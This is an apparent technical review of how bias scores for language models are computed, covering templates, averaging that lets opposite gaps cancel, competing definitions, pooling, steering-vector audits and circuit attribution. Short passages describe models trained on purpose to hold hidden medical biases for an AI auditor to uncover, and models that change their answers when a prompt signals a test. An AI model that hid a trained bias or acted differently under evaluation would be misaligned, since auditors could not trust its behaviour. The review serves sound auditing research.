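Models such as BERT give a word a different vector in every sentence, so the analyst has to choose which sentences to use. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) put each word into templates such as "This is Katie." and "Adam is there." and applied the same formula to the sentence vectors. They chose "semantically bleached" templates, which have as little meaning as possible, so that the result would depend only on the word.

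The words around a name still changed the result. One test by May and colleagues measured whether BERT associates women's names less than men's with competence. The effect size was −0.81 for names alone, 0.39 in bleached templates and 1.17 when the sentence described the person as an engineer. Only the last was significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Closely related tests also gave different results. With bleached templates, the p-value for BERT was 0.00001 for the association of gender with mathematics and the arts, but 0.14 for gender with science and the arts. May and colleagues suggest that the templates may not be as bleached as they had expected, or that cosine similarity may not suit these models.

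*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) tested the first explanation. If bleached templates added nothing, they should all give similar bias scores, but the scores from nine such templates correlated very weakly with each other, and some correlated negatively.

Templates can also make a result look more certain than it is. In one model, the effect size for European American and African American names on pleasantness was 0.52 and not significant for the names alone, but 0.32 and significant in templates. A likely reason is that the templates turn each name into several sentences, and the shuffling test counts every sentence as a separate piece of evidence even though the number of names is the same.

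### Ten thousand samples from Reddit

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced the templates with sentences that people had written. They searched 500 million Reddit comments from 2014 for the words in each test. For each sample they drew one random sentence per word, took the word's vector in that sentence and calculated an effect size. They drew 10,000 samples and combined the effect sizes with a random-effects model, a method from medicine and psychology for pooling studies whose true effects may differ:

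combined effect = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²).

Here dᵢ is the effect size in sample i, and σ² is the estimated variance of the effect between samples. Vᵢ should be the uncertainty of dᵢ, but Guo and Caliskan use the squared standard deviation of the word scores, which is the square of the denominator of dᵢ. Differences between mean cosines are usually small, so Vᵢ is probably tiny compared with σ². If so, the weights are nearly equal, and the combined effect is close to a plain mean.

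Guo and Caliskan tested four early models. For names of Mexican American women and European American men, paired with stereotypes about each group, the combined effect was 1.51 in ELMo and −0.32 in GPT-2. GPT-2 had the smallest biases overall and the greatest variation between contexts. Some other combined effects were also negative, which they attribute to words that occur more often in contexts that go against the stereotype.

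Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the effect was reversed. In a version with 1,000 samples, the effect for African American women and European American men in GPT-2 was 0.05, with a p-value of 0.06. These numbers imply that the effect sizes had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.0. If they were roughly normally distributed, nearly half of the samples had an effect in the opposite direction. A combined effect near zero therefore doesn't mean that the effect was near zero in most contexts.

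With 10,000 samples, the same effect fell to 0.02 but its p-value dropped below 0.01. The standard error shrinks as the number of samples grows, so even a trivial average effect becomes significant with enough samples. The calculation also treats the samples as independent, although they all use the same names and attribute words.

A second set of results suggests that the p-values are far too small. Guo and Caliskan repeated every test with one fixed set of sentences for all four models. In eight of the 56 combinations of test and model, the combined effect changed sign but was significant both times. For example, GPT-2's association of European American names with pleasantness went from −0.19 to 0.09, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰ each time. A p-value this small shows that the average is precise for one pool of sentences, but another pool could still give the opposite sign.

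Natural sentences can give a very different answer from templates. When tested for associating men's names with careers and women's names with family, ELMo had an effect size of −0.38 with May and colleagues' templates and 1.27 with Reddit comments. The two studies also pooled the model's vectors differently, so the sentences may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Small edits that reverse a gap

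A cleaner test changes only the wording. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) hand-edited templates from earlier benchmarks, for instance by changing the tense or replacing a word with a synonym. A small group of language-processing experts checked that the meaning stayed similar. The researchers then measured bias in versions of the RoBERTa model on four tasks.

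The clearest reversal was in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The benchmark pairs sentences such as "A doctor bought a coat" and "A woman bought a coat". The right answer is always "neutral", because the first sentence doesn't reveal the doctor's gender. With the original template, the model answered "neutral" 11.4 percentage points less often for female words than for male ones. When Seshadri and colleagues put both sentences into the passive ("A coat was bought by a doctor"), the model answered "neutral" 17.5 points more often for female words.

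The three edited versions averaged only 2.8 points, so the other two must have averaged about −4.6. Someone who saw only the overall average might conclude that the edits had removed the bias.

On a fill-in-the-blank task, the model associated about 21% of both positive and negative traits more strongly with men when the template was "[person] is [trait]". Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 67% of positive traits and 71% of negative ones. Changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6% and 3%.

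Reversals were rarer in sentiment analysis. Of 40 edits, 13 changed the result of the significance test, but only one turned a significant bias in one direction into a significant bias in the other. For toxicity detection, the benchmark adds up absolute differences between groups, so its score has no direction to reverse. The total difference for missed toxic comments rose from 1.22 to 2.77, while the total difference for false alarms fell from 7.69 to 5.78.

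More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If the bias varies between templates with standard deviation τ, and between word combinations within a template with standard deviation σ, the average over K templates with n combinations each has a variance of about

τ²/K + σ²/(Kn).

The inference benchmark has about two million word combinations but only one template, so averaging makes the error from word choice negligible without reducing the error from template choice. Seshadri and colleagues report a standard deviation of 17.1 points between template versions. With that much variation, an analyst would need about 73 independently chosen templates to reduce the standard error to 2 points.

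An average can also be stable while the individual results change. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, on the same texts under a second template. The average score for anti-stereotyped texts changed sign in two models and moved by at most 0.10 in the other three. But 13% to 23% of the individual choices between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped text changed.

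### Do opposite gaps cancel in CALM?

The obvious remedy is to use many varied templates. In *CALM*, Gupta, Venkit and colleagues (2023) took 224 templates from 16 existing datasets and filled each with 50 names from each of seven groups, three defined by gender and four by race or ethnicity. They noticed that a model's accuracy could differ greatly between groups on one template, while the groups' averages over all templates differed by 0 to 3 points. The table shows their example, Llama-2-13B on question answering, with the last column added for this report.

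| | Male names | Female names | Gender-neutral names | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 94% | 78% | 56% | 38 points |
| Template 2 | 38% | 88% | 96% | 58 points |
| Template 3 | 82% | 64% | 86% | 22 points |
| Average over 92 templates | 83.9% | 84.8% | 83.1% | 1.7 points |

Gupta, Venkit and colleagues attribute the similar averages to the diversity of the templates and consider them a strength of the benchmark. But opposite gaps that cancel would produce the same averages, and some gaps in the table do cancel. Male names scored 38 points above gender-neutral names on the first template and 58 points below them on the second. With 50 names per group, the standard error of such a difference is 7 or 8 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for either gap.

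The benchmark's own bias score shows roughly how much of the gap between groups cancels when accuracy is averaged over templates. The score is the average, over templates, of the gap between the best and worst group as a percentage of that template's average accuracy. These gaps can't cancel because they are never negative. For Llama-2-13B the score was 7.8%, whereas the 1.7 points between the group averages are only 2% of average accuracy, so averaging over templates removed about three-quarters of the typical gap.

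Some of that 7.8% could be noise, because chance differences create a gap between the best and worst groups even if the model treats all names alike. A score made up entirely of noise would rise by about 41% if the number of names were halved, but Gupta, Venkit and colleagues found that the scores barely changed when they went from 50 names to 25. Some gaps also recurred across models. Several models were more accurate with female names when the answer was "deputy", and less accurate with male names when the template contained words like "crying".

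So the similar averages are poor evidence that the benchmark is reliable. Better evidence is that rewording the templates changed the bias scores by less than 10% and kept the five tested models in the same order. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, similar edits cut the score on one older benchmark from 41.6 to 13.4.

### When a model answers only some prompts

Rewording can also change which prompts contribute to the average, because some models refuse to answer. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) studied decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They asked the models to rate places on topics such as the average intelligence of the residents, then correlated the ratings with infant mortality, a stand-in for poverty. A negative correlation means poorer places got lower ratings.

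To check whether the wording mattered, they reworded the prompt in four ways and tested two models on 500 places. These are the intelligence results for GPT-6 Luna, which saw either the coordinates or the name of each place:

| Prompt | Correlation, coordinates | Answered | Correlation, names | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.48 | 90% | −0.62 | 88% |
| Reworded introduction | −0.41 | 96% | −0.42 | 79% |
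| Paraphrased topic | −0.58 | 100% | −0.60 | 92% |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | −0.21 | 83% | −0.31 | 83% |
| Reversed scale | −0.49 | 39% | −0.01 | 64% |

With coordinates, reversing the scale left the correlation almost unchanged (−0.48 and −0.49), but refusals rose from 10% to 61%. The first correlation covers about 450 places and the second about 195, so at least 57% of the places in the first are missing from the second. If the model refused more often for certain kinds of place, the two correlations describe different parts of the world, and their agreement could be a coincidence. With place names, the correlation disappeared when the scale was reversed.

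Comparing the two prompts only on places the model rated under both would remove the difference in coverage. The other model, Jev-1.14, provides better evidence that the bias survives rewording, because it never refused. Under every wording, its correlation was at least as strong as −0.72 when the prompt gave coordinates and −0.83 when it gave names.

Refusals can make a model look fairer, because the study's main bias score multiplies the correlation by the average spread of the ratings and by the square of the share of prompts answered. For GPT-6 Luna with coordinates, the figures above and the reported spreads (0.10 and 0.14) give a score of about −0.04 for the original prompt and −0.01 for the reversed scale. The correlation was the same for both and the ratings were more spread out on the reversed scale, so the score moved toward zero only because the model answered fewer prompts.

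*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when models could choose "Prefer not to answer". One test asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to have made a toxic statement. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 100 means always choosing the same gender, Qwen3.5-27B scored 44.8 when it had to choose. When it was given the neutral option, it declined 84% of the time and scored 63.2 on the rest. It may have declined mainly where its preference was weak, or the extra option may have changed its other choices. Either way, the high rate of neutral answers did not mean the model was balanced.

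The answer format has a similar influence. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) compared multiple choice, rating scales and free text, and found that the format could reverse rankings, partly because free text allows refusals.

### Which contexts an average stands for

The share of each kind of context in a benchmark's average depends on how many templates of that kind someone happened to write. In the inference example, if the gap is −11.4 points in every active sentence and 17.5 points in every passive one, the average is zero when 39% of the sentences are passive. The same model would have a negative average on text with fewer passives and a positive average on text with more.

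Sampling natural sentences replaces these accidental shares with those of a real population, but it may be the wrong one. Guo and Caliskan acknowledge that Reddit comments reflect the biases of the people who write them. An average over comments from 2014 reasonably summarizes how a model represents names on Reddit, but it is a poor guide to how the model would treat those names in job applications.

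Templates may also be unrepresentative because models can respond to signs that a prompt is a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt made testing or gender more prominent. Its prompts mentioned testing or gender quite directly, so an ordinary template could have a smaller effect. The amount of information in the prompt matters too. Marcuzzi and colleagues found much stronger preferences when models compared two groups directly than when they judged each group separately, but only if the prompt didn't contain enough information to settle the answer.

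The mean is the right quantity when the contexts come from the intended use, in realistic proportions, and when gains in some contexts really make up for losses in others. For example, a company that runs a question-answering service might want to know whether its answers are less accurate overall for questions about women. It could find out by taking a signed average over a random sample of its users' questions, as long as it counts refusals as a separate outcome instead of dropping them.

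Biases that cancel out in an average often affect different people. If a hiring tool underrates women for engineering jobs and men for nursing jobs by the same amount, the average gap between men and women can be zero, but the bias against men in nursing doesn't help women who apply for engineering jobs.

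## Why do bias scores from the same model disagree?

The positive and negative gaps for that hiring tool average to zero, but their average size is above zero, so whether the tool counts as biased depends on how the analyst defines the score. Published definitions also differ in what they subtract and how they scale the result, and the same models can rank in opposite orders under different definitions.

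### Four definitions and 3,542 scores

In 2020, Bommasani and colleagues applied several definitions of bias to the word vectors they had built by averaging over sentences. They took vectors from every layer of nine models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They also used two older sets, Word2Vec and GloVe, which have one fixed vector per word. They scored a list of professions and a list of adjectives for gender, racial and religious bias. This produced 3,542 scores, one for each valid combination of model, layer, social attribute, definition and word list.

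For gender, the definitions score a word as follows, then average the scores over the list:

| Definition | Score for one word |
|---|---|
| Cosine difference | Cosine with the mean male vector minus cosine with the mean female vector, ignoring the sign |
| Distance difference | The same, with distances instead of cosines |
| Mean cosine | Average cosine with all the male and female words, ignoring the sign |
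| Gender direction | Cosine with the main direction of the differences between pairs such as "man" and "woman", ignoring the sign |

Which layers of the 12-layer BERT scored as most biased depended on the definition. For gender, the mean cosine rose until the second-to-last layer, the distance difference was highest near the first and last layers, and the cosine difference stayed mostly constant across layers. For religion, the mean cosine rose from layer 2 to layer 8 while the distance difference fell. Switching between professions and adjectives changed the size of the scores but had little effect on these trends.

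They also disagreed about which models were most biased. These are the gender scores for professions in four of the sets of vectors:

| Vectors | Cosine difference | Mean cosine | Gender direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.075 | 0.240 | 0.050 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 0.046 | 0.234 | 0.052 |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | 0.014 | 0.851 | 0.687 |
| RoBERTa, 12 layers | 0.008 | 0.855 | 0.041 |

RoBERTa is the least biased of the four models by the cosine difference and the most biased by the mean cosine. GPT-2 is more than ten times as biased as any of the others when measured by the gender direction.

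Much of the disagreement comes from the formulas. The mean cosine averages a profession's cosines with male and female words instead of subtracting one from the other. A profession with cosines of 0.86 with male words and 0.85 with female words therefore scores 0.855, although the two differ by only 0.01. A profession with cosines of 0.35 and 0.15 scores only 0.25, although the difference is 0.20. The mean cosine mostly reflects how close all the vectors are to one another, and they can be very close when a few dimensions dominate.

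The distance difference depends on the length of the vectors. It was 40.1 for the 24-layer GPT-2 and 0.64 for the 24-layer BERT. When Bommasani and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, the relative results matched those of the cosine difference. They also warn that the main gender direction may not represent gender well, because it explained less than 35% of the variation between paired words in most of their vectors. In GPT-2, this direction could be a dominant dimension that all words share.

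Some of the scores mostly measure other properties of the vectors, so these disagreements are weak evidence that bias itself is ambiguous. They do strongly suggest that a bias score means little without its formula. Bommasani and colleagues add that a low score shows only that a model has little bias under the definition that score uses.

### What absolute values hide

The published versions of the cosine difference and the distance difference keep the sign of each word's score. Bommasani and colleagues point out that if "programmer" is as male-biased as "homemaker" is female-biased, the signed average over the two words is zero. They therefore took the absolute value of each word's score before averaging.

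This prevents cancellation, but it discards the direction of the bias. In the invented scores below, positive means closer to male words:

| "Programmer" | "Homemaker" | Signed mean | Absolute mean | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The absolute mean is 0.2 whether the model follows the stereotype, reverses it or places both words closer to men. It also stays above zero when the scores are pure noise. The signed mean detects a general lean towards men. Reporting both means separates a general lean from opposite biases, but can't distinguish a stereotype from its reverse. To do that, the analyst has to decide in advance which words the stereotype predicts will lean each way, then take the difference between the two groups' scores, as the word embedding association test does.

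Biases in opposite directions also occur in real scores. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English, each followed by the same correct answer. The models scored the standard version higher by 0.43 on algorithm problems and 0.04 on mathematics, but lower by 0.08 on logic and 0.14 on planning. The plain average of these gaps is 0.06 in favour of standard English, and the average of their absolute values is 0.17. Neither average shows that the preference depends on the task. The reward models also use different scales, so those with the widest range of scores influence all these figures the most.

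### Taking a difference of differences apart

The association test's effect size is a difference of differences, so it can be large even when both groups of target words are closer to attribute list A than to list B, as long as that gap is much larger for one group than for the other.

The multilevel association test, which Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024) introduced in *ML-EAT*, reports the parts as well. Its first level is the usual effect size. Its second level measures each target group T on its own. For every attribute word a, let u(a) be the mean cosine between a and the words in T. Then

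d(T) = (mean of u over A − mean of u over B) / (standard deviation of u over A and B together).

The third level lists the four mean cosines between target groups and attribute lists, with their standard deviations. Each target group can be significantly closer to list A, significantly closer to list B, or neither, so nine patterns are possible.

Wolfe and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors, using the ten tests from the original 2017 study. Here are three of them:

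| Target groups | Attributes | Effect size | First group alone | Second group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.15 | −0.59 |
| Young names, old names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female | 1.05 | 0.38 | −0.33 |

Instruments are closer to pleasant words and weapons to unpleasant ones, as most readers would infer from the effect size. Old people's names are also closer to pleasant words, but by less than young people's names, so the effect size makes them look unpleasant. The mean cosines for old people's names are 0.07 with pleasant words and 0.02 with unpleasant ones, compared with 0.20 and 0.11 for young people's names. Mathematics and the arts have no significant association with either gender when measured separately. Their large effect size comes from differences of about 0.01 in the mean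 cosines.

The target groups had significant associations in opposite directions in only two of the ten tests, instruments against weapons and flowers against insects, and in none of the tests of social bias.

The parts can also explain why a score changes sign. Wolfe and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that compares images with text. They compared its vectors for images of White and Black people with those for pleasant and unpleasant words. The effect size was 1.05, in favour of White people, when they used the words alone, but −1.20, in favour of Black people, when they put each word after "a picture that brings to mind". Both results were significant.

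Both groups were closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones, with and without the prompt. For both groups, the mean cosine with unpleasant words was higher by 0.02 without the prompt and by 0.01 with it. The sign of the bias score depended on a difference between the groups too small to appear in these rounded figures, and dividing that difference by an equally small standard deviation made it look large. An analyst looking only at the scores might wrongly conclude that the prompt had reversed the model's racial bias.

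Each group's association also needs careful interpretation. If pleasant words had higher cosines with all names because they are more common than unpleasant words, both groups of names would look pleasant, but this would not be evidence of how the model represents age. The difference of differences removes this shared offset, so it can be the better measure for comparing groups. Repeating the second-level measurement with neutral words would show how much of each group's association is specific to that group.

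Finding no significant association for each concept separately is also weak evidence of no bias. In word vectors trained on historical books, Wolfe and colleagues found that the effect size comparing the gender associations of mathematics and the arts fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s. They consider the rise misleading because neither subject had a significant association with gender in either period. But in the 1990s, mathematics leaned slightly towards men (0.38) and the arts slightly towards women (−0.18). Two associations can be too weak to detect separately even if the difference between them is real.

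### How much does pooling matter?

The scores also depend on how the analyst turns several token vectors into one. Two recent studies give different impressions of how much this matters, but neither compares bias scores directly.

In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when fine-tuning had made a model more biased. They trained one version of a model on harmless examples and another on a harmful dataset, then blended the two in different proportions to get seven versions in all. In each version, they measured how far the representations of social groups had moved towards those of negative sentences, such as ones about shame or pain, and away from those of positive ones.

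They did this in two ways. A standard sentence association test compares the sentence vectors by cosine. Their own reference-based method first describes each sentence by its cosines with 1,000 fixed sentences, so that vectors from the original and fine-tuned models become comparable, and then measures distances between these descriptions. The table shows how well each method identified cases where the model's written answers had become more biased, measured by AUROC:

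| Pooling over tokens | Standard sentence test | Reference-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.778 | 0.964 |
| Maximum | 0.791 | 0.882 |
| Last token | 0.760 | 0.882 |
| Average (standard deviation) | 0.776 (0.013) | 0.909 (0.039) |

The choice of pooling hardly affected the standard test but did affect the better method, which worked best with mean pooling. Jeliński and colleagues think the mean worked best because averaging over tokens removes noise.

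The standard test's bias scores could have changed even though the AUROC was stable. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if a different pooling rule doubled every score. It could also stay the same if the rule changed which cases the test got wrong but not how many.

The evidence that the reference-based method needs the mean is also limited. It covers only the last layer of one Llama model, with 63 observations from seven versions and nine topics. The figure of 0.964 also depends on the cutoff for how much more biased a model's answers must be to count as a case. Jeliński and colleagues chose the cutoff that gave the best separation. With a fixed cutoff and the same pooling, the method reached only 0.89, so the choice of cutoff mattered about as much as pooling. They call for a systematic study of pooling and layer choice.

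In Elle's study, an average over tokens did not reflect a difference in performance. Elle used existing pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in standard English and one in African American English, and made other versions of the standard texts by adding random character errors or translating them into other languages. For each version, Elle averaged the activations over all tokens and computed the cosine similarity with the average for the standard text. By this measure, African American English was at least as close to standard English as most of the other versions. But it lowered accuracy on reasoning problems by 3.09 percentage points, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points for character errors and translation.

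Pooling is a possible cause. If the dialect changes a few tokens in a way that matters for the answer, averaging over the whole text would dilute that change. In support of this, a classifier could distinguish the two dialects with at least 99% accuracy from a single activation at the step where the model answers.

But Elle didn't compare pooling rules, and the cosine alone could produce the same result. A dimension with large values in every text can keep the cosine close to 1 under any pooling rule, even if the dialects differ in a smaller dimension that the model uses to reason. Also computing the cosines at the answer step would help separate the two explanations.

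### Choosing the most sensitive test

Some researchers choose a pooling rule by how much the resulting vectors vary. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues, 2023) extended the association test to 24 languages besides English and compared ten ways of getting a word's vector. These included using the first of the pieces BERT splits the word into, or the mean of those pieces, taken from one layer or averaged over all layers.

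To choose between them, Mukherjee and colleagues defined a quantity called sensitivity. For each word list, they calculated the cosine distance between every pair of words and took the variance of those distances. They then averaged the variances over the four lists in each test and over six tests. BERT's input vectors, which don't depend on context, had the highest sensitivity, followed by FastText, an older type of word vector. Because the study was about vectors that depend on context, the researchers chose the method with the next highest sensitivity, which averages over all hidden layers and all pieces of a word.

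They present sensitivity as a heuristic for comparing methods, not as a measure of bias. But it is a poor guide even for that purpose, because it compares words only within the same list, while the association test depends on comparisons between lists. If the words within each list (flowers, insects, pleasant words and unpleasant words) are all equally far from one another, sensitivity is zero, even when flowers are much closer to pleasant words and insects to unpleasant ones. A dimension that encodes word frequency, on the other hand, would raise the variance within each list without providing any information about bias.

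The choice of vectors can affect whether a bias score is positive or negative. For Chinese and Japanese, methods that used BERT's hidden layers consistently gave positive scores, while FastText and BERT's input vectors gave mixed or negative ones. If researchers chose between these methods by sensitivity, that choice would partly determine whether they reported a stereotype or its reverse.

Mukherjee and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue for human translations of the word lists, because these more often gave larger effects than machine translations. A larger effect doesn't prove that human translators capture the meaning better, though they may well do so. In German, a gender bias was significant with machine translation but not with the full human word lists, which also included gendered forms and German-specific words. It is better to choose a method by checking its scores against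 something outside the vectors, as Jeliński and colleagues did with the model's written answers.

### Audits with access to activations

An auditor who can change a model's activations can test whether a bias affects its decisions. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) did this for simulated decisions in court, lending, university admissions and medicine. For race, they built a steering vector from texts in African American and mainstream White English. For each test case, they removed the activation's existing component along this vector, then added the vector at strengths from −1 (White) to 1 (Black). The bias score is the slope of the model's decisions against steering strength.

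They compared this method with changing the prompt, and tried two versions of each to see whether the results agreed. One type of prompt quoted the defendant in one of the two dialects, and the other stated the defendant's race. They also built another steering vector from texts in which people wrote from the perspective of a racial identity. These are the results for convictions, where positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants:

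| Model | Prompt, dialect | Prompt, stated race | Vector from dialect texts | Vector from identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul 7B (a legal model) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The two steering vectors always gave the same direction of bias, for both convictions and death sentences. The two types of prompt gave different directions for convictions in Saul and for death sentences in all four models, although most of the scores for death sentences were small. The steering vectors differed in size for Saul, partly because they came from different layers.

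Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering gives more robust measurements. But for convictions in the other three models, both types of prompt showed a bias against White defendants, while both steering vectors showed a bias against Black defendants. Each method gave consistent results, so consistency can't show which one is right.

The conflict between the prompts may also be real. A model could convict speakers of a dialect more often but show the opposite bias when the prompt mentions race, perhaps because its training discouraged open prejudice. The steering vectors may agree partly because they are similar, with cosines between 0.58 and 0.84. They could also share something besides race, such as an informal style. However, Cyberey and colleagues report that another way of changing the prompts confirmed risks that their standard prompt test had missed.

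The audit's bias score is a signed average over test cases, so a model could pass because opposite effects in different cases cancel. Reporting the slope for each case would reveal this. A straight-line slope can also miss a bias that appears at both ends of the scale, for instance if convictions rose whenever the model represented race strongly in either direction.

A tool for finding biases is easier to test on a model whose bias is already known. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases when answering medical questions. The models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, chose aggressive treatment for young patients or chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor then questioned 163 of these models and described any suspected bias, and a separate model rated the description from 1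 to 5.

The auditor could also use one of three tools with access to activations. One steered the model towards honesty, and the other two translated activations into words or labelled features. All three improved the ratings on race compared with questioning alone, but steering lowered the ratings on age by 0.21.

One possible reason is that the auditor had 15 turns and each use of a tool took two of them, so an uninformative tool left fewer turns for questions. Questioning alone worked best when the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. The correlation between how often a model did so and the auditor's rating was 0.79. How much a tool adds may therefore depend on what the model's answers already reveal.

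Model quality also correlated with the visibility of bias in opposite directions for gender and race. When one of the tools translated the models' activations, models that were better at general conversation produced fewer words related to gender bias (a correlation of −0.40), while models that were more accurate on medical questions produced more words related to racial bias (0.49). These correlations use different measures of quality, so they can't simply be averaged.

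A single rating averaged over the three biases would hide these differences. For example, if steering raised the rating for race by 0.21, the gain would cancel the loss on age, and an auditor might discard a tool that helps to find racial bias. If the gain on race were larger, the average change would be positive, and the auditor might use steering to look for age bias, where it made the results worse.

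## Do summed attribution scores miss important parts of a model?

An audit can reveal a bias without showing which parts of the model produce it. Researchers look for the parts responsible for a behaviour using circuit discovery, a search for the few connections a model needs for a task. The usual methods estimate how much each connection matters, then add up the estimates over tokens and prompts, so effects of opposite sign can cancel.

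### How edge attribution patching works

Circuit discovery treats a model as a network of components, mainly attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An edge connects one component's output to another component's input. A circuit is a small set of edges that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task without the other edges.

A common test task is indirect-object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The output measure, M, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". To test an edge, researchers run the model on this prompt, replace the value the edge carries with the value it carries on a prompt about other people, and record the change in M. This takes a separate run for every edge. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues count about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small on such prompts when each token position is treated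 separately (*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, 2025).

Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. For an edge from component u to component v,

score = (z\* − z) · ∇M,

where z is u's output on the original prompt, z\* is its output on the other prompt, and the gradient ∇M gives the rate at which M changes with each number in v's input. If u's output changes by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so replacing the edge's value should raise M by about 0.5. The estimate assumes that M keeps changing at the same rate, which makes it less reliable for large changes.

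A negative score means the edge helped the model prefer "Mary", and a positive score means it worked against that answer. Both kinds matter, so researchers usually rank edges by absolute score. They then build the circuit backwards from the output, repeatedly adding the highest-ranked edge that leads into the circuit so far.

### Two errors from adding up positions

The same edge exists at every token position, and automatic methods commonly add its scores over positions before ranking it. Here are three edges with invented scores:

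| Edge | Scores at five positions | Sum | Sum of absolute scores | Largest absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, −9, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| C | 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Edge A has the largest score at any single position, but its positive and negative scores nearly cancel, so the sum ranks it last. Edge B has a small effect at every position, so it outranks edge C, which is far more important at position 3. Haklay and colleagues call these two errors cancellation and overestimation. Taking absolute values before adding moves A to the top but leaves B ahead of C.

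The sum estimates the effect of replacing an edge at all positions at once. Doing that to A would change M by only about 1. The sum is misleading if the analyst wants to know which edges the model uses at which positions. It is also sensitive to small errors for an edge like A, because a 10% error in the first score would change the sum from 1 to 0 or 2.

Haklay and colleagues measured both errors in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For cancellation, they compared a ranking that added absolute scores over positions and prompts with one that added signed scores over positions within each prompt before taking the absolute value. For overestimation, they compared the sum of absolute scores over positions with the largest absolute score at any position. The table shows how much of the selection differed between the two rankings in each comparison. The figures in brackets are the differences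 when they used the same rule on different data.

| Edges selected | Cancellation | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% (3.9%) | 17.5% (3.6%) |
| Top 5% | 13.4% (2.4%) | 14.6% (2.1%) |
| Top 10% | 12.1% (2.3%) | 12.4% (2.2%) |

Changing the rule altered the selection more than four times as much as changing the data. Researchers have to test the resulting circuits to find out which selection is better, because these percentages only measure how much the selection changed.

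### Scores by position

Haklay and colleagues' remedy is to score each edge separately at each position. They also score the connections through which an attention head draws on earlier tokens. The original formula can't score these because it only works when both ends of an edge are at the same position, so they recalculate the head's output with one of its inputs replaced and multiply the change by the gradient at that output.

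Position 7 may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another, so scores by position can't simply be averaged over prompts. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans that always come in the same order, add up an edge's scores within each span, and average the totals over prompts. In prompts like "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the span "Subject" can be "war" or the longer "Black Plague".

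A language model can define and apply the spans. It did better when the researchers marked the tokens that most influenced the output of the model under study. With these marks, it separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as human researchers had. Without them, it put all four digits in one span.

Haklay and colleagues tested the circuits by measuring how often a circuit's most probable next token matched the full model's. Position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges than the older method's circuits on all three tasks, which covered indirect objects, years and gender bias in pronouns. On the years task in GPT-2 small, they reached the same agreement as the older circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

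Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted. A circuit that ignores position has to include an edge at every position or at none, so in a 12-token prompt it may include 12 edges when only one is needed. That could explain a factor of about 12, and the rest probably comes from choosing better edges.

The method doesn't remove all cancellation, because it still adds signed scores within a span and averages signed totals over prompts. If an edge has scores of 5 and −5 on the two tokens of "Black Plague", its score for that span is zero.

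### A small total loss and a large change at the top

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found less cancellation by a different measure. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to predict D. They scored each edge at each position, using a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. Adding the signed scores over positions kept 87% to 93% of the total absolute attribution, and the rest cancelled.

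A loss of this size can still change which edges rank highest. Suppose an analyst selects the top five of 100 edges. Summing absolute scores gives four edges 40 each, the fifth 30, the sixth 20, and the other 94 edges 1 each, for a total of 304. Only the fifth edge has scores of opposite sign, 16 and −14, so its signed sum is 2. Adding signed scores keeps 276 of the 304, or 91%, but the sixth edge replaces the fifth, which changes 20% of the selection.

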